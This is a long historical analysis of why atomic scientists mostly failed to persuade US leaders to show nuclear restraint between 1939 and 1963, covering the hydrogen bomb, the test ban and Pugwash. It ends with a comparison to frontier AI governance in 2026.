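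Truman had already made his decision on the hydrogen bomb when his three advisers came to see him on 31 January 1950, according to a post on the Oxford University Press blog. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and everyone nodded. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman did not read the supporting analysis.

Members of the General Advisory Committee had followed the secrecy rules and stayed out of the lobbying, which Rabi later regretted. They also failed to develop their best idea, the proposal by Fermi and Rabi. Bundy found no record that anyone asked either man to explain it further, and no evidence that Acheson ever studied it. Oppenheimer told George Kennan at the State Department that any plan less strict than the 1946 plan would cause too much debate to get through the government in time.

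Bundy thinks that Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given, because a president who renounced the bomb and then saw the Soviets test one would have suffered severe political damage. But Bundy objects that nobody proposed a test ban to Truman. He does not claim that Stalin would have accepted one, and the little evidence that exists suggests that the Soviet government never hesitated to build the weapon. Truman received the advice of October 1949 and rejected it, but it may have been impossible to carry out in the form that most of the committee preferred.

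### The panel of 1952

Opponents of the Super tried again before its first test. In April 1952 Acheson appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament, with Oppenheimer as chairman and Bundy as secretary. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles of the CIA among its members. The panel proposed that the United States postpone the test, planned for November, and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test a hydrogen bomb.

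The panel members argued that a successful American test would prove a hydrogen bomb was possible and push the Soviets to work harder on theirs. They also thought hydrogen bombs would help the Soviet Union more, because the United States and its allies had more large cities to lose. They believed America had a big enough lead in atomic bombs to risk a delay.

Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, answered that the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it. He doubted that the Americans could always detect Soviet tests from outside the country, and he hoped that a lead in hydrogen bombs might frighten the Soviets into disarming. A similar hope had already failed once, when the Soviets did not accept the American plan of 1946 even though only the United States had the bomb.

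Acheson and Robert Lovett, the new Secretary of Defense, dismissed the proposal in October, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it. Truman never saw the proposal. On 1 November the first full hydrogen device destroyed the Pacific island it stood on.

The panel had more success with another recommendation, made in January 1953, that the government be more open with the public about the arms race. The new president, Dwight Eisenhower, liked the idea. It led to a public information effort called Operation Candor and influenced his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations that December. But the panel had meant openness to prepare the country for disarmament, and Eisenhower mostly treated it as a goal in itself.

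### Oppenheimer loses his access

In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, with Strauss now its chairman, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. William Borden, who had helped write McMahon's long letter to Truman, had accused Oppenheimer of being "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. A three-man board under Gordon Gray held hearings in April and May 1954 and voted two to one against restoring the clearance. The commission agreed in June by four votes to one.

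The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) gave defects of character and association with communists as the reasons for its decision. Some of the evidence was damaging, including Oppenheimer's admission that in 1943 he had told a security officer a false story about a Soviet attempt to obtain information from him. The commissioners also accused him of leaving Glenn Seaborg's view out of the 1949 hydrogen bomb report. Seaborg, the only committee member absent from the meeting, had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that he could not conclude that the country should not build the weapon, and Oppenheimer had not passed this on.

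The majority insisted that neither the commission nor Gray's board had attached any importance to Oppenheimer's opinions about the hydrogen bomb. This is hard to believe, because Time's *THE ATOM* quotes the board's finding that the project would have gone ahead with "considerably more vigor" if he had supported it enthusiastically, and that opposition to it had affected the country's security. Ward Evans, who dissented from the board's decision, found no evidence that Oppenheimer had hindered the work.

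Smyth cast the Atomic Energy Commission's only vote for Oppenheimer and complained that "powerful personal enemies" had aided the investigation. Thomas Murray, another commissioner, voted with the majority but wrote that the government could not command a citizen's enthusiasm for a policy. The Energy Secretary vacated the commission's decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

The case showed other advisers that officials might use unpopular advice against them years later. It also split the physicists, many of whom never forgave Teller for testifying that he would feel "more secure" if Oppenheimer had no say in such matters. According to a LexisNexis guide to presidential science papers, scientists' influence was already declining in the early 1950s, and this quarrel sped up the decline.

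### Fallout and Sputnik

Public fear of radioactivity gave scientists a new way to press for limits. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, more than twice what its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September. Scientists later found that milk and children's teeth contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance from the tests that collects in bones. The chemist Linus Pauling gathered the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists for a petition against testing and gave it to the United Nations in January 1958.

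Pauling could do this because fallout crossed borders and independent scientists could measure it. In 1945 Szilard could not tell the public that the bomb existed. Public alarm alone was not enough to halt testing, though. In June 1954, three months after the Bikini test, Eisenhower's National Security Council decided against a halt.

For most of his first term, Eisenhower was interested in a test ban, but nearly all his technical advice came from people who opposed one. As late as June 1957, Lawrence and Teller told him that more tests would produce a "clean" bomb with little fallout. On 4 October, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Soon afterwards, Eisenhower met with scientists in the Oval Office for what the physicist Hans Bethe called an "unforgettable hour" (Rigden, *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, 2007).

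In November Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of MIT, as his science adviser. According to the Eisenhower Library's *Office of Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, he also moved an existing advisory committee into the White House, enlarged it and renamed it the President's Science Advisory Committee. Szilard and Bohr had relied on a President's relative and a Supreme Court justice to carry their memoranda, but the committee's members could directly give Eisenhower a second opinion on what the Atomic Energy Commission and the weapons laboratories told him.

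### From the experts' talks to the test ban

In January 1958 the National Security Council ordered a study of whether the United States could detect secret tests, and what each side would lose if testing stopped. Bethe, who had publicly criticized the hydrogen bomb decision in 1950, led the study panel. It also included members from the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, so the likely opponents of a ban took part in the technical work (Lay, 1958, *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*). The panel reported in March without recommending a policy. The science committee discussed the findings in April, and Killian told Eisenhower that a halt in testing would favour the United States. Later that month Eisenhower proposed technical talks to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

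Experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. They agreed that a network of about 170 stations on land, with some ships and aircraft, could detect most explosions as small as about five thousand tons of TNT. The day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty and to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviets did the same. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn, and none of them resumed until September 1961.

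New American data showed that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts at Geneva had estimated. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, also calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect suspicious events on Soviet territory. By early 1963 they were asking for seven inspections a year, and Khrushchev was offering two or three.

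The negotiators got around this disagreement by leaving out underground tests. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect violations for itself. Fermi and Rabi had proposed relying on this kind of detection in 1949, but the treaty came more than ten years after the first hydrogen explosion, too late to prevent the weapon. It greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow the arms race, since the United States and the Soviet Union both carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

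In *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, Sarah Bridger credits scientists with an important part in achieving the test ban treaty, which she describes as the culmination of elite physicists' efforts to influence policy. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista also credits contacts across the Cold War divide. According to a Physics Today review of his book *Unarmed Forces*, he traces in detail how Khrushchev's approach to the test ban changed.

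But scientists had argued for a test ban for years before the two governments signed one. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and voters wanted an end to fallout. The scientists' clearest contribution was to work out which tests governments could monitor without inspectors, so a usable agreement was ready when the two leaders wanted one.

### Pugwash and missile defence

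American and Soviet scientists also met privately at the Pugwash conferences, named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists gathered in July 1957. Rotblat, who had been unable to explain why he was leaving Los Alamos, was one of the main organizers. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) treats Pugwash as a political actor in its own right and stresses its importance for relations between scientists and their governments. Many participants advised officials at home, so an argument made at a meeting could reach a government without a formal proposal from either side.

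The best-documented example concerns anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. American physicists thought ABMs would make the arms race worse, even though they were defensive. If one country builds 100 interceptors that can each stop one warhead, its rival can cancel the effect by adding 100 warheads, or by adding cheap decoys that the interceptors can't distinguish from real ones. Both countries have then spent more without becoming safer. Even if the interceptors don't work, the rival may add the warheads in case they do.

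American scientists explained this to Soviet colleagues in 1964 and suggested a treaty to limit the defences, according to Physics Today's *Arms control physics*. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government, though in June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still telling President Johnson that defensive weapons were not a cause of the arms race. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. They reduced this to one site each in 1974.

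Soviet participants gave the talks much of the credit. In a 1972 assessment of Pugwash, Millionshchikov listed six international agreements that he thought had grown out of its proposals, though as a leading member he had reason to be generous. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes a letter from the 1980s in which a group of Soviet scientists told the Federation of American Scientists that American physicists had played key roles in convincing their senior colleagues. The Soviet scientists wanted American help against a new missile defence programme, so they too had a reason to praise the earlier talks.

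The Soviet government had other motives for agreeing. Interceptors were expensive, the system around Moscow could not have stopped a large attack, and in 1969 the US Senate had narrowly approved an American system that might have turned out better than the Soviet one. Bargaining might have led to similar limits without Pugwash. Even so, Soviet leaders had at first believed that defence was good, and scientists they trusted gave them a reason to think otherwise. The evidence of influence on Moscow is more direct here than for any earlier attempt by atomic scientists.

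The scientists had less effect on offensive weapons. In June 1969 George Rathjens and Jack Ruina, two former Pentagon science officials, sent Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, a proposal to stop testing missiles that carried several warheads. The tests continued, and the 1972 agreement on offensive missiles did not limit the number of warheads per missile. Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, after some members publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner.

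### What is left in late 2026

The ABM Treaty survived its most serious early challenge, the space-based defence that President Reagan proposed in 1983. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* describes how Soviet scientists advised their government to develop cheaper countermeasures instead of copying the American programme. But President George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, and in December 2001 he gave six months' notice that the United States would leave. The treaty ended in June 2002, after 30 years.

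Other US-Soviet agreements have also ended. The table includes two later ones, in which scientists had a smaller role, to show how much remains of the system that began in 1963. Most of the dates come from *The Perfect as the Enemy of the Good* in The Montreal Review.

| Agreement | What it limited | In force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | From 1963 | No expiry date, and no known withdrawal by the United States, Britain or Russia |
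| SALT I interim agreement | Launchers for long-range missiles | 1972–1977 | Expired |
| ABM Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles | 1972–2002 | Ended when the United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1988–2019 | Ended when the United States withdrew |
| New START | Deployed long-range warheads, to 1,550 on each side | 2011–2026 | Expired, with no replacement |

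The test ban has lasted longest, and even countries that never signed it now follow it. China, one of them, carried out the last known atmospheric test in October 1980. The treaty is also the least restrictive of the five, since it allows countries to build any number of weapons and test them underground.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new deal. Six months later, the two governments were not holding such talks, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

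In late September a Kremlin spokesman said that US-Russian arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and did not commit to reducing their arsenals (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). One analyst considered it a success for China to have avoided committing to three-way nuclear negotiations (quoted in Cole, 2026, *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit*).

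## Explanations of why most of the attempts failed

Between 1939 and 1963, atomic scientists appealed to presidents, cabinet secretaries, Congress and the public, but governments refused most of what they asked for. People who have studied these attempts disagree about why. Some think the scientists failed because they held no power themselves. Others blame their political inexperience, bad timing, secrecy or quarrels with one another. Perhaps no advocate, however skilful, could have got Truman and Stalin to agree. Each explanation fits some of the failures, but a harder test is whether it also fits the attempts that worked.

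### Nine attempts compared

In the table, "fit" means how closely a request matched what the leader already wanted, and "outside pressure" means pressure from voters, legislators or allies. The entries for fit are partly a matter of judgment.

| Attempt | Access | Timing | Fit with the leader's aims | Unity among experts | Outside pressure | Adoption | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
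| Einstein's letter, 1939 | Yes, through Sachs | Before any decision | Close | Low; Fermi doubted a bomb | None | Small: a committee and $6,000 | Bush took over the work in 1940 |
| British MAUD findings, 1941 | Yes, through Bush | Before the decision | Close | Fairly high by autumn | From Britain | Full | Lasted |
| Bohr's approach, 1944 | Yes, to both leaders in person | Before the bomb existed, but after the pact with Britain | Poor | Untested; few knew of it | None | None | None |
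| Franck Report, 1945 | Second-hand, to Stimson | After the Interim Committee's advice | Poor | Split | None | None | None |
| Szilard petition, 1945 | None | After Truman's decision | Poor | Split | None | None | None |
| Campaign against the May-Johnson bill, 1945–46 | To Congress more than to Truman | Before the vote | Poor at first | Split; senior advisers backed the bill | Strong | Large, except on secrecy | Partial; the military later gained custody of weapons |
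| Acheson-Lilienthal plan, 1946 | Official | Before the US position was settled | Partial for Truman, poor for Stalin | High among its authors | Weak | Baruch altered it and Stalin refused it | None |
| Advice against the hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Official | Before the decision | Poor | Committee united, other scientists opposed | Only against the advice | None | None |
| Test ban, 1957–63 | Official from 1957 | Before the decision | Close | Split | Strong | Partial; underground tests continued | Still in force |

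Bohr's approach, the Franck Report, the petition and the advice against the hydrogen bomb all achieved nothing. In all four cases, the leader did not already want what the scientists were asking for, and nobody outside the government was pushing him towards it. The attempts that achieved something had a leader who already wanted the same thing, pressure from outside the government, or both. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan is the doubtful case, because Truman wanted some form of control but would not risk much to get it.

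Access to leaders explains the results much less well. Bohr met Roosevelt and Churchill in person but changed nothing, while the young scientists who helped defeat the May-Johnson bill had very little access to Truman.

### Do only decision-makers affect decisions?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis's case study, *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, draws the most pessimistic conclusion, that "in order to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker" (quoted in Langosco, 2022, *Linkpost*). They think prestige, access, expertise and good arguments are not enough, even together. Bohr is the best example, since he had all four and came away suspected of leaking secrets.

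Lerangis's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (Palladium, 2021) compares Szilard with Vannevar Bush. As a young man in Berlin, Szilard had no credentials, but he approached the leading physicists and won their respect by his ability. He expected Washington to work the same way. But Bush and Conant were sorting through a great many proposals, all supposedly vital to the war, and they ignored most of what reached them outside official channels. When a British scientist urged Conant in early 1941 to speed up work on fission, Conant "quickly terminated the conversation and forgot the incident". Bush told Lawrence that he was in charge, and that Lawrence could either use the internal procedure or act as an outsider.

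Bush had gained this power by going around official channels himself. In 1940 he wanted a new agency for wartime research that would report directly to the President. He first won support in the military, Congress and the administration, above all from Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide. Hopkins then took him to see Roosevelt, who approved the agency in less than ten minutes. Bush later agreed with critics who had called it "an end run, a grab". Szilard tried similar manoeuvres, but he had no organization ready to carry out his plans, whereas Bush could call on experienced research administrators who were used to working in a hierarchy.

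Several people who held high office still failed to get the decisions they wanted. Bard was a member of the Interim Committee when he asked for a warning to Japan. In July 1945 Stimson sent Truman his own proposal for a warning, in *The Secretary of War (Stimson) to the President*, after the Secretary of the Navy and the Acting Secretary of State had approved it. He wanted the warning to say that Japan might keep its dynasty, but the Potsdam Declaration left this out. In September he proposed an approach to Moscow, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that some people at the cabinet-level discussion thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

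Henry Wallace, by then Secretary of Commerce, also failed to change Baruch's plan in July 1946. He told Truman that the Soviet Union could bargain only with American ignorance of its research and its uranium, and that the plan would make it reveal both immediately.

Burja and Lerangis could correctly reply that Truman, not any of these men, was the decision-maker. But if only the president counts, their claim is much less useful, because it offers nothing to a scientist, or even a cabinet secretary, who is choosing how to act. Even a president's decision may not last. Roosevelt decided at Hyde Park to keep sharing atomic information with Britain after the war, and Truman ignored that decision.

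Any explanation of the failures also has to account for people outside government who partly succeeded, such as Szilard in 1939. Katja Grace, who was studying Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked the historian Alex Wellerstein in April 2014 how much the letter to Roosevelt had mattered (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). Wellerstein doubted that it had affected when the United States built the bomb. He suspected that without the committee that followed the letter, a similar one would have formed elsewhere in the government, perhaps in the Navy, which was already looking into fission. He thought Vannevar Bush was the only person with "the power and will" to turn a small research effort into a programme to produce bombs. Grace reached much the same conclusion. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration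 of the work.

This answer works well for Szilard but less well for Oliphant. Wellerstein himself considers the British findings the real turning point, and Oliphant held no American post when he came to the United States to ask what had happened to them. Bush and Roosevelt made the decision, but scientists with no authority over either man gave them the main reason for it.

The campaign against the May-Johnson bill is harder for Burja and Lerangis to explain. Lerangis accepts that it worked "to an extent", but notes that it produced civilian control rather than control by scientists. On the test ban, they could say that scientists succeeded because Eisenhower had brought them into the White House. That is a fair point, but it supports being close to the decision-maker rather than being the decision-maker. Szilard remained outside the White House. In 1963, the year of the treaty, he offered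 to take a proposal about Berlin to Khrushchev, and McGeorge Bundy politely declined on Kennedy's behalf.

Another reason to doubt the claim is Ord's list of 16 people who seem to have had large effects on the development of the bomb, some of whom may have changed its timing by a year or more. Only three of the 16 were heads of government. But many of the others had their effects without persuading anyone. Briggs slowed the American programme by filing away the British report, and Klaus Fuchs helped the Soviet one by spying. Ord also warns that his list favours people whose actions were easy to observe and who turned out to matter. It therefore can't show how much influence a concerned and dedicated person should have expected beforehand.

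Langosco was not fully convinced by the strong claim and accepted a weaker one, that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they deal with. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. The strong one is defensible mainly because of the word "reliably", since no outsider in this period got everything he wanted, but neither did insiders like Stimson and Bush.

### Political skill and the inner circle

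Zaidi and Dafoe give the scientists more credit. They argue that scientists had significant power to shape proposals, and that nobody could have written the Acheson-Lilienthal plan without a scientist's help. But they think scientists had much less control over what happened to the proposals afterwards, because Truman and a few people around him made the important choices, such as appointing Baruch, and the scientists could only react to them.

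Officials also found it easy to dismiss scientists as naive or disloyal. When Einstein called for world government in the late 1940s, the State Department joked that the man who had popularized the fourth dimension could think in only two. In early 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard under the Logan Act for publishing an open letter to Stalin in the *Bulletin*. The act forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments in a dispute with the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe advise technical experts to spend time learning how politics works and finding allies, which they think may contribute more than a little extra research.

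Some evidence suggests that skill mattered. The Federation's members won after finding allies who together had millions of votes. The General Advisory Committee lost the 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb after staying out of the lobbying, while Lawrence and Teller made their case around Washington.

But political skill can't explain why the same person succeeded with one request and failed with another. Bush was probably the most capable political operator among the scientists and engineers. He got his agency in 1940 and his bomb programme in 1941, but in September 1944, with Roosevelt still alive, he could not get a proper discussion of postwar control. A year later, according to Grace's interview with Wellerstein, he urged Truman to choose international collaboration over a secret arms race. Some people thought this would mean giving up the gun on America's hip during difficult negotiations.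 Bush answered that there was "no powder in the gun", because the United States could not draw it.

Bush's ideas influenced the offer Byrnes took to Moscow, but Bush never controlled the policy. In November 1945 he complained to Stimson that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular". In 1952 he was on the panel that wanted to postpone the hydrogen bomb test, but its proposal did not reach Truman.

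Bush had lost a patron when Roosevelt died, which may explain part of the change. But he had also gone from offering Roosevelt more power, in 1940 and 1941, to asking presidents to limit the power they had. Fermi's record is similar. The government accepted his advice in June 1945, when he and the rest of the Scientific Panel saw no alternative to using the bomb, and rejected it in 1949, when he opposed building the hydrogen bomb. The government's response seems to have depended more on what these men asked for than on how well they asked.

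### Lateness, secrecy and sunk costs

The Franck Report and the petition both came after the Interim Committee had advised using the bomb. Bad luck contributed to this. One commenter on Langosco's review suggests Szilard might have succeeded if Roosevelt had died a little later. A few more days would not have been enough, since Szilard's appointment was with Eleanor Roosevelt and was almost four weeks away. Even if she had passed on his memorandum, he would only have gained access to a president who had already rejected an approach to Moscow.

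Lateness can't fully explain the failures, because Bohr and the General Advisory Committee both gave their advice before the leaders had decided, and both failed. Still, none of the late attempts succeeded, so being early probably helped. A decision that looked final could sometimes be reopened, though. Truman had already backed the May-Johnson bill, and its sponsors had tried to finish the public hearings in a day, but the scientists' protests helped to reopen the question. Nobody could use public protest this way in June 1945, because the public did not know about the bomb.

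Secrecy harmed requests for restraint much more than proposals for a bomb. Six of the nine attempts took place in secret. Officials adopted two of these, the 1939 and 1941 proposals to investigate or build a bomb, which needed no public support because Roosevelt was already sympathetic. The other four were requests for restraint. The scientists making them needed a way to put pressure on a reluctant leader, and secrecy rules left them without one.

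Secrecy also made policymaking worse. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, there was little serious work on international control before Hiroshima, largely because so few people knew about the bomb. Military planners didn't know how many bombs the country had. A January 1946 war plan assumed that the Air Corps had 196, when the whole country had about seven.

Szilard had helped to start this system, which made his later attempts harder. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard's campaign for self-censorship was probably his most important contribution. The people who set up the early arrangements expected them to be temporary, but the Army eventually took them over, and in August 1945 Groves used them to stop Szilard from publishing his petition.

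The later dispute over missile defence shows how much public pressure could add to a technical argument. In *Not just Oppenheimer*, von Hippel (2024) describes how President Johnson decided in 1967 to deploy interceptors despite his science advisers' objections. The Defense Department then chose sites in the suburbs of large cities, where residents feared that one of the interceptors' nuclear warheads might explode by accident.

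The suburban protests gave members of Congress a reason to read the technical case against the system, which Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, two senior government advisers, set out in *Scientific American*. Even after the Nixon administration moved the interceptors away from the cities, the Senate approved the first two sites only on the Vice President's tie-breaking vote. Advisers had made much the same case to Johnson in private and failed to persuade him. The scientists benefited from the protests, although the protesters were worried about their homes and had not come to share the scientists' view of the arms race.

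Such pressure is hard to keep up. Von Hippel writes that the atomic scientists' influence faded soon after their victory over the May-Johnson bill, as the public lost interest and the scientists went back to research and teaching.

Sunk costs are a weaker explanation. Byrnes's worry about justifying the bomb's cost to Congress probably made officials less willing to refrain from using it. But the government had spent very little on the hydrogen bomb by January 1950, and Truman still went ahead. The money spent may have reinforced the decision to bomb Japan without being the usual reason leaders rejected restraint.

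### Divided experts and the limits of their authority

The scientists never agreed on a single policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* summarizes a 1962 book in which Robert Gilpin sorted them into three schools. Members of the "control" school wanted international rules for atomic energy, which the Franck Report had also called for. Supporters of "finite containment" accepted that the United States needed atomic bombs to restrain the Soviet Union but were reluctant to keep building more powerful weapons. Supporters of "infinite containment", including Teller and Lawrence, thought an arms race was unavoidable until the two countries had settled their political differences. Many people moved between the first two positions, including Oppenheimer. In September 1947 he still thought the control proposals were sound, but he saw the basis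 for them disappearing.

These divisions let a leader choose the experts who agreed with him. In June 1945 the Interim Committee could cite the Scientific Panel against Franck's group, and in 1950 Truman could point to scientists who wanted the hydrogen bomb.

But scientists were just as divided over efforts that succeeded. Von Hippel notes that Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a letter asking Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill quickly, and the bill still failed. Lawrence and Teller opposed a test ban, whereas the General Advisory Committee members present unanimously opposed an all-out hydrogen bomb programme. Disagreement seems to have done the most harm when the leader heard mostly one side, as Eisenhower did on the test ban before Sputnik. He needed to learn that the experts disagreed. Gilpin thought disagreement could help prevent errors, and recommended having scientists with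 opposing political views challenge one another.

Officials often did not think scientists' expertise extended to policy. Byrnes recalled that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking" had made "an unfavorable impression" on him. Lerangis, in the Palladium essay, concludes that officials considered Szilard's knowledge relevant to developing the bomb but not to deciding what to do with it. The commenter on Langosco's review thinks this was reasonable, because the military had no reason to treat physicists as authorities on how to use a weapon.

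The line officials drew between technical matters and policy was defensible on some questions. Szilard knew no more than Stimson about what would make Japan surrender, and probably less. But officials sometimes misclassified questions. How long the American monopoly would last was partly a scientific question, and Byrnes relied on Groves for the mistaken claim that Russia had no uranium.

This explanation also fits two of the successes. In 1941 Roosevelt needed to know whether a bomb would work, and in 1958 Eisenhower needed to know whether instruments could detect secret tests. Both presidents accepted that these were questions for scientists, and the answers greatly affected policy. The campaign against the May-Johnson bill succeeded differently, because the scientists could also speak as people who would have to work under the law. A technical argument was not enough by itself. Fermi and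 Rabi's 1949 proposal also depended on detecting tests, but nobody developed it into something Truman could consider.

### When a better hearing might not have helped

The scientists failed to persuade some leaders, but their proposals might not have worked even if those leaders had agreed. Zaidi and Dafoe think that clearer and better-informed American policymaking would probably not have produced international control in 1945 or 1946. They find only unlikely circumstances that might have, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945, or the United States and the Soviet Union having equal military power, which would have made a balanced bargain easier to find. Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet counterproposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

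If this is right, Bohr, Stimson and Oppenheimer could have won every argument in Washington and still not prevented the arms race. Von Hippel is more sympathetic to Bohr and thinks his concerns were correct. Stalin gave his programme far higher priority after Hiroshima, reportedly telling its leaders that "the balance has been destroyed". His reaction supports Bohr's warning, but it is weaker evidence that Bohr's remedy would have worked, because Stalin had started the programme in 1943, before Bohr approached anyone.

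The structural argument applies only to proposals that needed Soviet consent. The United States could have given Japan a clearer warning or delayed its own hydrogen bomb test without Stalin's agreement. American leaders were free to accept the scientists' advice on both, so their reasons for refusing it matter more in explaining those failures.

Getting a proposal adopted did not guarantee a good result either. Ord quotes Einstein as saying in 1947 that he "would have done nothing" had he known Germany would fail to build a bomb. Ord thinks racing Germany was reasonable given the evidence available in 1939. He tries to judge the scientists both by what they knew at the time and by what happened later. He credits them with significant foresight, great effort and some notable successes, but finds that they were "not obviously creating good effects overall". One reason is that spies passed their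 technical work to Moscow, which did a lot to speed up the Soviet bomb.

Ord's verdict is harsher than a list of rejected memoranda would suggest, because it counts the weapons the scientists built as well as the advice they gave. Burja and Lerangis ask why leaders did not listen, while Ord asks whether the scientists' efforts left the world better off. Szilard's 1939 letter could have been a modest success at getting leaders to listen and still have been a mistake by Ord's standard.

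### How much nine cases can prove

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the whole period is in some ways a single observation, because one large shock could have changed all the outcomes. They therefore recommend studying how leaders formed beliefs and responded to information, instead of relying mainly on outcomes.

The nine attempts are not independent. Szilard took part in four of them, and five took place under Truman, including three of the four complete failures. An apparent general rule about leaders may therefore partly reflect Truman in particular. The table also lists five possible causes for only nine cases, so an explanation could fit by chance.

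"Fit with the leader's aims" is an explanation especially prone to hindsight bias, because once a leader has refused something, it is easy to conclude that he never wanted it. Evidence from before the decision helps. Roosevelt told Sachs in 1939 that he wanted to stop the Nazis from blowing America up, and Eisenhower was interested in a test ban for years before he proposed talks. There is less such evidence for Truman in 1945, and historians still disagree about how open his mind was.

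Well-known failures may also be overrepresented. Wellerstein told Grace that popular histories put Einstein and Szilard at the centre because they make a better story, while academic historians pay more attention to the institutions that produced the bomb. People are less likely to write a book about advice that an official quietly accepted. If there was much advice of this kind, scientists had more influence than these nine attempts suggest.

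Whether an attempt counts as a failure also depends on the end date chosen. Bertrand Russell and Einstein's 1955 manifesto asked people to "learn to think in a new way" about war, and it led to the first Pugwash conference two years later. According to von Hippel, Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said that those lines had inspired the "new thinking" behind Soviet policy in the 1980s, about thirty years after Einstein's death.

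## How frontier AI development differs from the bomb project

The nuclear cases can guide people who want to influence AI leaders only where the two situations are alike. Zaidi and Dafoe listed the main differences in March 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Private companies were developing AI, whereas governments had controlled and funded early nuclear technology. AI already mattered to the economy, its science was more public, and other countries would find it harder to monitor than nuclear technology. Its accident risks were also harder to understand and manage. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, but they saw no similar point at which the strategic value of AI would level off.

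Most of the list still holds in December 2026, but the entry on secrecy has dated badly.

### The argument over the nuclear analogy

People who run AI companies use the comparison with nuclear weapons to argue for control. In the spring of 2023, three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" (Carnegie Endowment, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. American officials have used the same history to argue for a race. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites a 2024 report to Congress that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. It also cites an Energy Secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project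 2" in 2025.

Critics reject both uses of the analogy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it conceptually flawed, especially because AI is a general-purpose technology. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's research centre CISAC, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

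*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts the differences but argues that the comparison is useful even without close similarity, because it gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between states, helps them see which policies are likely to fail, and shows that governments once took very ambitious plans seriously. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they can't justify any particular lesson. If similarities and differences both count as useful, no comparison can fail, so each lesson has to be judged by whether the condition behind it still exists.

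The table compares nine such conditions. The last two columns are judgements about how each difference affects someone who wants an AI leader to show restraint.

| Condition | Bomb project | Frontier AI, December 2026 | Persuading a leader | Making the result last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | US government | Private companies | Easier, because governments can add pressure | Harder without a law |
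| Rivals | None close, though scientists feared Germany | Several companies, in the United States and China | Harder | Harder |
| Secrecy | The public did not know of the bomb | The public knows of AI but can't use the strongest models | Easier than in 1945, mainly for insiders | Harder |
| Decisions | Few, and hard to reopen | One or more for every new model | Easier | Harder |
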